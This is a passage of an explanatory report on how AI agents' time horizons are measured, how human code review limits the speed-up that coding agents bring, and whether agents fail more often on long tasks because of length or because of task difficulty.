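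Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, too few harder tasks remain to show where its success rate falls to one half, so the upper limit of the confidence interval becomes very high. Adding long tasks helps. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 4.4 times the estimate with the old set of tasks and 2.3 times with the new one. The second set in the November report addresses the same problem, though the report's title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

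The estimates also depend on technical choices. When METR ran its original tasks with different evaluation software, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and the one for o3 fell from 94 to 78. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR replied in March 2025 that because growth is steep, such errors have fairly little effect on the predicted dates of future abilities. A tenfold error in every horizon is 3.3 doublings. This shifts the date at which agents reach a given task length by about two years if the doubling time is seven months, and by one year if it is 3.6 months. The argument is good for planning several years ahead, but it is little help to a developer deciding what to delegate this afternoon, who needs to know whether agents can handle four-hour tasks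 or 40-hour ones.

The same developer might want a 99% horizon, which METR doesn't publish. A reliable estimate would need far more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. It would also be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If one short task in fifty had a scoring error that made success impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon. METR expects the 99% horizon to be growing at a similar rate, but it is therefore extrapolating from the 50% and 80% trends.

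### A check on the human times

Every horizon depends on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much errors in those estimates matter. METR treats its average of the successful human attempts as exact. This leaves out failed attempts, the uncertainty of an average based on a few people, and the roughness of the estimates for tasks nobody completed.

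ErnestScribbler carried these uncertainties through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
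| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |

People who give up on a task would often have needed more time than those who finished. Leaving out their failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which makes agents' time horizons look shorter too. With the largest error in the table, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few long tasks.

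An error that multiplies the length of every task by the same amount also multiplies every horizon by that amount. This moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind. More capable people may have attempted the harder tasks and finished sooner than a typical professional would, which would make the long tasks look too short. Correcting for this would lengthen recent models' horizons more than those of earlier models, so growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

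*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, found that time horizons double every 4.8 months, close to METR's recent estimates. But it estimated a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 24 minutes for GPT-4, about six times METR's figure. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon, at least on tasks that a program can score.

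### If the trend continues

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trends to tasks that would take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours). It presents the resulting dates as extrapolations, not forecasts of when agents will replace software products. Starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the waiting times would be:

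| Doubling time | Until a month-long task | Until a year-long task |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 131 days | 9 months | 24 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 40 months |

These are dates for succeeding half the time. At the fastest of these rates, 80% success would come nine months to a year later.

The pace could change in either direction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in horizons has come from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If so, a slowdown in spending on computers would also slow the growth in horizons. But AI now does some of the work of improving AI, which could speed up that growth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the company has probably already crossed a threshold it set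 for itself, at which AI is making overall progress in capabilities twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic said more cautiously that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Horizons may not need to grow indefinitely for agents to take on very large projects. In her March post, Cotra observed that an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people. A month-long project is easier to divide, and teams nearly always split projects that take years. If most large projects consist of tasks lasting a few weeks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others carrying it out.

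Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole in ways that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

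## The view that human review now sets the pace

Even a team that could divide a six-month project cleanly among agents would have to check the agents' work. Some developers think this checking now determines how quickly software gets finished, and that agents able to take on longer tasks will mostly lengthen the queue of code waiting for review. Many of these developers like coding agents and use them every day.

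### Writing used to be the slow part

The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) states this view most fully in *Agentic Code Review*. He writes that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it, so review kept up without anyone planning for it, and people learned how the whole system worked by reading each other's changes. Agents can now write a thousand lines in less time than Osmani needs to read a paragraph, while people read no faster than before, so the slow step is now a person becoming confident that a change is right.

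Osmani (2026) wrote in an earlier essay, *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, that review becomes "the rate limiter" when output grows faster than people can verify it. One of his examples is a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request to OCaml, a programming language. The maintainers rejected it because nobody had time to review such a large change, though the code wasn't necessarily bad. They also found AI-generated code more taxing to review than human-written code.

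In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) makes the same argument in terms of queues. Code often waited days for a reviewer in the past too, but writing it usually took longer than reviewing it. If changes now arrive faster than people can deal with them, the backlog grows. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. After a while, many changes in such a backlog are too out of date to merge, and their creators may have lost interest.

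Salesforce, a large business software company, saw something similar in its pull requests. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that the amount of code grew by about 30% after developers adopted AI tools, and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Developers wrote code faster, but pull requests took longer to get through, and the delay increased every quarter. The time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, and Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer really engaging with these changes.

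That reading is plausible, but the account includes no review times or defect rates, and it introduces a review tool that Salesforce built in response. Some of the largest changes may have contained a lot of routine code that needed little attention. Still, bigger changes should normally take longer to check, so a falling review time is a bad sign unless something else has made checking easier.

### A ceiling on the speed-up

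Speeding up one stage of a process has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose writing takes a share f of the time needed to deliver a change, and agents make writing s times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, delivery becomes faster by this factor, known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If writing code takes 30% of delivery time, doubling its speed makes delivery 1.18 times as fast, and writing code ten times as fast makes delivery 1.37 times as fast. Even instant code writing would make delivery only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% of the time remains.

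The gain disappears if the extra code slows down the other stages enough. A change might take ten days, with three for writing, two for review and five for everything else. Writing the code instantly would cut this to seven days, but if review then took five days instead of two, delivery would take ten days again.

The ceiling depends heavily on the kind of work. Someone building a new program alone might spend 80% of the time writing code, which would make the ceiling a fivefold speedup. This may be one reason solo developers and large firms report such different experiences with the same agents. The ceiling also rises if agents speed up other stages, such as debugging or gathering requirements. It is therefore set by the stages that agents don't speed up, and Osmani and Ronacher think human review is the main one.

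### Why queues grow so quickly

Review can become a problem well before reviewers run out of capacity. In the simplest queue model, changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and a single reviewer who can handle an average of μ a day takes them in order. The average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

For a reviewer who can handle ten changes a day, this gives:

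| Changes arriving per day | Average time to return a change | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 7 | 0.33 days | 2.3 |
| 8.75 | 0.8 days | 7 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

A 25% increase, from 7 to 8.75 changes a day, makes the average time 2.4 times as long because work arrives unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to do on Monday can't save that time for Thursday, when six changes arrive at once. A busier reviewer has fewer quiet periods in which to catch up. At ten or more changes a day, the queue keeps growing.

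Real review differs from this model in many ways. For example, review times may be more regular. If every review took exactly a tenth of a day, the averages would be shorter but would still double, from 0.22 days at 7 changes a day to 0.45 days at 8.75.

Larger changes also reduce the number a reviewer can handle. If each change takes 15% longer to check, the same reviewer can manage only 8.7 a day, just below the 8.75 arriving, so the backlog grows without limit. Both the number and size of changes are increasing at Meta. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that changes per developer there rose by 51% in a year and the amount of code in each change by 106%.

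Changes that need more work come back for another review. If 20% of all reviews end this way, seven new changes a day lead to 8.75 reviews a day, as if new work had increased by 25%. If 30% do, they lead to ten reviews a day, which is all the reviewer can do, and the queue never settles at a stable length. An agent's success rate therefore affects how long everyone waits for a review, including people whose own changes are fine.

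Two reviewers who each get 8.75 changes a day would return each change in 0.43 days on average, instead of 0.8, if they shared a queue. This only works if either of them can review any of the changes.

### Why firms can't easily add reviewers

If agents write the code, the people who used to write it have time to review. A firm could in principle expand review as quickly as it adopts agents, but several obstacles make this difficult.

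A reviewer needs to know the system. The textbook chapter *Modern Code Review* describes research in which reviewers had to keep the existing software, the proposed change and the ideal solution in mind at once. A developer from another team may understand the new lines but not know what they will break elsewhere. Reviewers usually learn this from experience with the system, and reviewing an unfamiliar part of it is slow at first.

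Reviewers also need to know what the change is for. A reviewer can ask a human author why they chose one approach over another. Agents often reason about such choices too, but Osmani points out that developers usually discard this reasoning once the code exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. He quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani thinks better tools can largely fix this, for example by attaching a record of the agent's decisions to the pull request. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the change should be made.

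Only some people can approve important changes, because someone has to be accountable if a change fails. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, would send changes to payments, access rules or database structure to the engineer who owns that area. A firm can't quickly add more of these engineers. At Salesforce, senior reviewers spent their days switching between several large AI-assisted changes, which left them less able to analyse each one.

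Finally, developers don't much want to review code. Houck reports earlier research in which they ideally wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on review, and doubts that asking them to do more is a lasting solution.

### Bigger tasks are harder to check

Long changes take more time to read and are harder to understand. According to *Modern Code Review*, reviewers mostly read a change from beginning to end only when it has fewer than 175 lines. With larger changes they jump around, for example starting with the easy parts. The pull requests at Salesforce were often more than five times that length. They also mixed several kinds of code, such as server logic, settings and screens. The review page displayed these file by file, so reviewers had to work out which pieces belonged together.

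If human review sets the pace, the size of each delegated task matters, because larger tasks are more likely to fail and usually produce larger changes, in which failures are harder to find. The agent from the first section succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks and 82% of one-hour tasks. If its attempts are independent, reviewers spot every failure, and reading time is proportional to task length, a team that delegates 12 hours of work as a single task will review an average of two attempts, or 24 hours' worth of code, before one succeeds. If the team delegates the work as twelve one-hour tasks, it will review about 15 hours' worth. The gap is wider if large changes take disproportionately long to understand, and narrower if every review also takes a fixed amount of time, such as for remembering what the project does.

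Developers can't always tell in advance how much code a task will produce. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* describes a non-critical feature that looked simple but ended up as 50,000 lines. The code seemed to work, but the developer couldn't release it unread because an outage would have done too much damage. The developer found it much harder to review than the same amount of code written by a person.

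Osmani advises having agents deliver small changes, even when they could make one enormous change. This limits the size of each change but not the length of the task, since an agent can work for a day and deliver its results in ten parts. Small parts are easier to understand and to reject individually, but someone still has to read all ten.

### What developers report

Surveys suggest that many developers share this view. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders…*, reports on a November survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. It covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. Among the results:

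| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| Pull requests per developer have risen by at least 25% since adopting AI tools | 50% |
| Pull requests have grown in size | 67% |
| Review cycles have become slower | 38% |
| Review cycles have become faster | 25% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
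| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |

CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review and so benefits if firms believe that human reviewers can't keep up. The survey is also small and records opinions rather than measurements. Even if the responses are accurate, they don't show that review is the main constraint everywhere, since more than half of respondents didn't name it as the biggest bottleneck and a quarter said review had become faster. The 26% figure is also less alarming than it sounds because it excludes people who are fairly confident.

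*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) provides better evidence, drawn from 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large software company. It found that AI-assisted coding increased the burden on reviewers, partly because there were more and larger pull requests and partly because authors took less responsibility for their own changes. The shortage of review time is therefore partly a matter of behaviour. When an author submits code without reading it, the reviewer has to spend at least as much time as the author saved. Developers in the study thought it helped to move the burden back to an earlier stage, give review more support and resources, and direct reviewers' attention to what matters most.

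### The same backlog in security and research

Something similar happens in other work where AI produces things that people have to check. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, uses its Claude models to find security flaws in widely used software. Outside security firms check some of the findings, and Anthropic reports flaws to the maintainers of the affected projects, who have to fix them. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) and the November ones from a public dashboard by Anthropic (2026):

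| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of fixed ones by about three. Maintainers got faster, and the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%. But the number without a fix rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of these are recent reports that maintainers haven't had time to fix.

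Too few people are available to check the findings and to fix the flaws. Outside firms have reviewed only about a sixth of the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate them. The company's new service sends unreviewed reports straight to projects that ask for them, which is faster but leaves the checking to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But the outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so curl may not be typical.

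The security company VulnCheck is harsher about the project. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, with 15 added since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compares the criticism with Anthropic's figures and finds it partly justified and partly based on a misreading. By either count, maintainers have not fixed most of the flaws reported to them.

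Academic conferences face a similar problem with papers. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major theoretical computer science conferences. Feige adds that AI can speed up reviewing too. But a conference that still relies on experts to judge each paper can't quickly find more experts.

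One response is to limit submissions. ICLR, a machine learning conference, allows each author to submit at most 20 papers for 2027, and newcomers only one. Ronacher describes a stricter limit at Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust.

The conferences' remedies resemble those that developers propose for code. In the STOC video, authors must show that they understand their work before anyone reviews it. Similarly, Osmani would refuse to review a pull request unless it has a stated purpose and proof that someone has run the code. ICLR, a machine learning conference, limits authors to 20 papers for 2027 and newcomers to one. Ronacher describes a stricter limit at Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone not already trusted.

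### Reading less closely

Review capacity isn't really fixed, because an overloaded reviewer can read less of the code. In the queue model, a reviewer who spends half as long on each change can handle 20 a day. If 8.75 changes arrive a day, each then takes about 0.09 days to get through review, so the delay almost disappears.

Skimming reduces the delay but lets more faults through. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of changes contain a serious fault, that careful reading catches 60% of those faults, and that skimming catches 30%. With seven changes a day and careful reading, about 0.6 faulty changes a day get through. With 8.75 changes and skimming, about 1.2 do. The team's figures for speed look excellent, but about twice as many faults reach users, and they may not become visible for months.

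There are signs that this is already happening. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. However, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests. "Nobody can read all of that line by line", Gill told Kerner, "so people skim". Osmani cites data from Faros AI, which also sells to software teams. In that data, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI, although nobody had decided to stop reviewing them.

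Deliberately reading less code can be sensible. Even before agents, human reviewers seldom caught deep logic errors, so reading less may lose less than it seems, although it also means that colleagues learn less about each other's code. Osmani no longer thinks a person should read every line. He would match the effort to the harm a mistake could do, with a glance for a small settings change and several checks plus a human expert for anything that handles payments. In an October 2026 piece quoted by Willison, he and two co-authors called the question of whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong.

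It is hard to tell which changes are risky. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which ones need closer attention. A change that looks harmless may affect something important, and finding that out can require the careful reading the team was trying to avoid.

Another approach is to put the human effort in before the agent starts. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents at once and releases about 40 pull requests a day. Chen has largely stopped reading the code. Instead, he writes detailed plans, lets agents work on them for hours, and relies on an automated check before each change goes in. Chen says the quality of the plan determines how long agents can work unattended. But he has no large team and no ten-year-old system to protect, and Osmani thinks a team with many users would soon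 see more failures if it copied him.

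## Does length itself cause failure?

Whether anyone can safely leave agents working for hours, as Chen does, depends partly on why agents fail more often on long tasks. Each extra step may add some risk. Or longer tasks may be more likely to include something the agent can't do at all, such as using an undocumented internal system or guessing what a customer meant.

### Bad luck or a missing ability

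If an agent has a 16% chance of failing any half-hour piece of work, purely by bad luck, it will complete about half of all two-hour tasks, since each contains four such pieces. An agent that can always do 84% of pieces and can never do the other 16%, with no luck involved, will also complete about half of them. The two agents' success rates will match at every other task length too.

Both assumptions produce the half-life curve that Ord derived in 2025 from a constant chance of failure per minute, so even a perfect fit to that curve would not show what causes failure.

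The remedy depends on why the agent fails. If it fails by chance, someone should check each piece and have the agent redo the failed ones, which is the remedy under the step model. If it lacks an ability, redoing the piece wastes time, but splitting the task still shows which piece is the problem, so that a person can do it, supply missing information or try another model. Anyone who can recognise such pieces in advance can delegate a task that has none of them without splitting it, however long it is.

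Real agents presumably fail for both reasons, so what matters is how much each contributes.

### Where the half-life goes wrong

A constant failure rate puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon. That was close to METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, but later models fit much less well:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life | METR's 80% horizon |
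|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 3 hours 50 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | about 17 hours | about 5 hours 30 minutes | about 3 hours |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the ones Ord used. For the last three models, METR's 80% horizon is between a tenth and a fifth of its 50% horizon. A small part of this gap may come from the fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, which had also made every curve slightly too shallow. METR says this generally lowered the 80% horizons. The GPT-5 figures predate the correction.

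But the gap also appears in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a separate analysis that refitted METR's data for ten leading models. (This is Ruiqi Zhao, not the lead author of *Failure as a Process*.) In the fitted curves, the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, below the roughly one third that a constant half-life predicts. Agents fail more often on short tasks than the half-life predicts, and less often on very long ones.

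### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) suggested that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, an idea that came from a puzzle in cancer research. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person, yet it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether errors also become less likely to make an agent fail the longer it works.

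He fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds one number, κ, to the half-life formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

As before, h is the 50% horizon. If κ is 1, the formula is the same as Ord's and the risk per minute is constant. If κ is above 1, the risk rises as the task goes on, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the risk falls. With κ at 0.6, for example, the risk is 60% lower ten hours into a task than one hour in.

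Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model. They were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones and about 0.37 for people. With a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives these success rates:

| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Larger models had a lower risk of failure throughout, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton concluded that scaling makes agents less likely to fail, but does not give them the human tendency to fail rarely once a task is well under way. He warned against relying too heavily on this conclusion because there is little data for weaker models.

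These results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because κ was clearly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wasn't enough, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits better. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% one. That should have meant an unusually low κ, but its estimate was about the same as other agents'.

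METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull. Each fit better for seven of the models Hamilton compared, and METR's fit slightly better overall. They differ widely for very easy tasks. The 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

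If the risk of failure did fall during a task, splitting tasks could do harm. An agent might become less likely to fail because it has learned its way around the project, and it would lose that knowledge in a fresh start. With κ at 0.6 and a one-hour horizon, the agent has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task in one go. Splitting it into four one-hour tasks would reduce the chance of getting them all right the first time to 6%.

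### How a mix of tasks imitates falling risk

This conclusion is uncertain because no one directly observed the risk falling. METR's curve compares separate tasks of different lengths, and Hamilton acknowledges that the data can't separate a task's length from its difficulty.

Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of task. On the easy kind it has a half-life of ten hours, and on the hard kind 30 minutes. Its risk never changes during any task. Averaged over both kinds, its success rates are:

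| Task length | Success rate | Average risk per hour since the previous length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 59% | 41% |
| 2 hours | 47% | 21% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 7% |

The risk of failure appears to fall from 41% an hour to 7% because the agent fails at nearly all the hard tasks once they last more than an hour or two. The rest of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on the easy ones. Demographers have known about this effect for decades, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his original paper.

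Zhao proves that whenever the steepness of METR's curve is 1 or less, a suitable mix of tasks with constant risks reproduces the curve exactly. The steepness is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data meet this condition.

Tasks in which the risk rises can also produce the same curve if their difficulty varies more. The curve can rule out only a risk that falls faster within tasks than it does along the curve. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant risks and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for most agents.

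Ord was right to drop the idea that an agent has one half-life for all tasks. But the fits don't show that its risk of failure declines during a task, because the agent may instead have a different half-life for each task.

### Why a second try often fails too

Repeated attempts at the same task reveal differences between tasks. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, few tasks would have the same result on every attempt. If it could do half of the tasks and not the others, all of them would have the same result each time.

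In METR's data, an agent's chance of success seems to depend on more than task length. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the attempts by agent and task, and found that in 83% of the groups the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If length alone determined the chance of success, that share should have been about 60%.

This limits what retries can achieve. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Take "sometimes" to mean half the time. One attempt succeeds on 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 of the tasks, or 50%. At least one of two attempts succeeds on 1/3 + 1/3 × 3/4, or 58%. With coin tosses it would be 75%, and the difference grows with more attempts:

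| Attempts | At least one success, with METR's three groups | At least one success, if every task were a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 75% |
| 3 | 63% | 88% |
| 5 | 66% | 97% |
| No limit | 67% | 100% |

After GPT-5 fails a task once, its next attempt has only a one-in-six chance of success, because the task is probably one that it never solves. After two failures, the chance is one in ten. By then it makes more sense to find out what went wrong, or change the instructions, than to run the agent again. If GPT-5 solves a task once, it has an 83% chance of solving the same task again, which is useful to know for recurring work.

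The example is rough because METR normally makes only six attempts at each task, and an agent with a 90% chance of success would succeed all six times more than half the time. GPT-5 would therefore have eventually failed some of the tasks it "always" solved, and some that it "never" solved may have been possible. But retries also did little for the Devstral-2 agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. Five attempts raised the share of problems solved only from 63.5% to 76.2%. If the problems had been equally hard for the agent, five attempts would have solved over 99%.

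### Equal lengths, unequal difficulty

Tasks of the same length differ so much that length may not be a good guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of METR's tasks from the results of 26 AI models, as exam boards estimate the difficulty of questions from students' answers. They then compared these estimates with how long the tasks take humans.

Overall, the time a task takes a human was a good predictor of its difficulty for agents. Each doubling of length made tasks harder by a similar amount, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty stayed about flat. That exception is hard to explain if length itself causes failure. An agent with a half-life of 15 minutes should then succeed on 91% of two-minute tasks and only 25% of 30-minute ones, rather than about equally often on both.

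The flat stretch mainly affects the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian get almost the same curves as METR for the strongest models, but they see no guarantee that the relationship will stay so regular for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours METR's set covered.

Human time is an even less reliable guide to difficulty outside software. METR found that agents' horizons are far shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, so an hour of human time doesn't represent a fixed amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also point to two studies in which human time predicted success poorly, METR's attempt to measure horizons for understanding videos and one by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of economically useful tasks.

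Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length can by themselves widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose an agent always solves tasks up to the difficulty of a typical two-hour task and never solves harder ones. Its 50% horizon is two hours. If about a third of tasks are more than five times harder or easier than is typical for their length, its 80% horizon is about 31 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, because tasks must be that short for the agent to solve even fairly hard ones.

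In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. One is the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of typical difficulty for their length. The other is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated 21 minutes for the first and 48 seconds for the second, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. The second is much shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it.

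Moss concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons about tenfold by treating all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR fits its curve to the results of every task, including hard ones, so the variation in difficulty already affects the curve's shape. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to say that METR's figures describe typical tasks. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

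Barry thought the models disagreed because of the tasks that nobody had timed. METR relies on estimates for these, and a bad estimate looks just like an unusual level of difficulty. If an expert guesses that a four-hour job takes one hour, it looks like an extremely hard one-hour task. Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both figures, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss's 48 seconds is therefore probably too low.

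The distinction is still useful to someone who delegates work. Moss's two figures differ because only one assumes that the task isn't unusually hard. A developer who knows a project may be able to recognise its unusually hard tasks, and can then give the agent longer tasks from the rest than the random-task figure would allow. But if the developer misjudges a task, the agent is likely to keep failing at it.

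### Looking inside a task

Repeated attempts can also help to show how the risk changes while the agent works, which METR's curve can't. Zhao's method is to take tasks of some length, say one hour, and find the share that the agent completes in a single attempt, then the share that it completes in both of two attempts. The last step is to find the task length at which the single-attempt curve has dropped to that second share.

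The comparison works because an agent that succeeds twice at the same task has faced its risks twice. If an agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks in a single attempt and 35% in both of two attempts, we can look for the task length at which single-attempt success also falls to 35%. If that length is two hours, doubling the length doubles the risk, so the risk per hour is constant. If it is 90 minutes, risk grows faster than task length. If it is four hours, risk grows more slowly than task length.

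When Zhao applied this to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of falling risk, and most suggested rising risk. For Claude Opus 4.6, a task needed to be only about 45% longer to carry twice the risk. When each model was considered separately, the results pointed to rising risk with 95% confidence for nine of ten leading models in METR's newer data and all five in the older data. An anonymous conference submission that Zhao cites independently reached a similar conclusion.

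The finding is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten models in the newer data showed a clear rise in risk. Attempts that METR launched together might also have failed together, for example because of a fault in a shared computer system, which would make the risk seem to rise more than it does.

Even if the numbers are right, they describe how the risk of failure changes during a task only if the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't confirm this, because each task has one length and METR records only whether the agent succeeded at the end. Zhao shows that when such data fit both explanations, that longer tasks are harder from the start and that risk rises as the agent works, no statistical method can distinguish them.

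### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao therefore ran four experiments in which every long task began with the same steps as a shorter one. The models received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, they multiplied the current value by the next number in one list and added the next number in the other. A program could check every value. Zhao used 100 new problems in each experiment, gave each problem to the model eight times at each length, and specified the main tests before seeing the results.

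In every experiment, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared:

| Experiment | Model | Steps in the two versions | Drop in runs with all shared steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 percentage points |
| Second, more random output | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 |
| Second, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 |
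| Third | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 |

In the first experiment, 87% of runs got the first 24 steps right when those were the whole task, but only 72% did when 24 more steps followed. Something about the larger task made the first 24 steps harder, and compounding errors can hardly explain this, since the extra steps came afterwards.

The longer lists were the main cause. In some runs, Zhao gave the models the long lists but asked only for the first half of the answers. For Qwen3-8B in the third experiment, the longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps changed it by 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. (An extra sentence in the instructions accounts for the rest of the difference and slightly raised accuracy.) For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and asking for more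 steps lowered it by 11.4.

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read), far fewer than a coding agent reads before it changes anything. The models may have lost their place in the longer lists or in their own reasoning, which also became longer. The experiments can't separate these two explanations.

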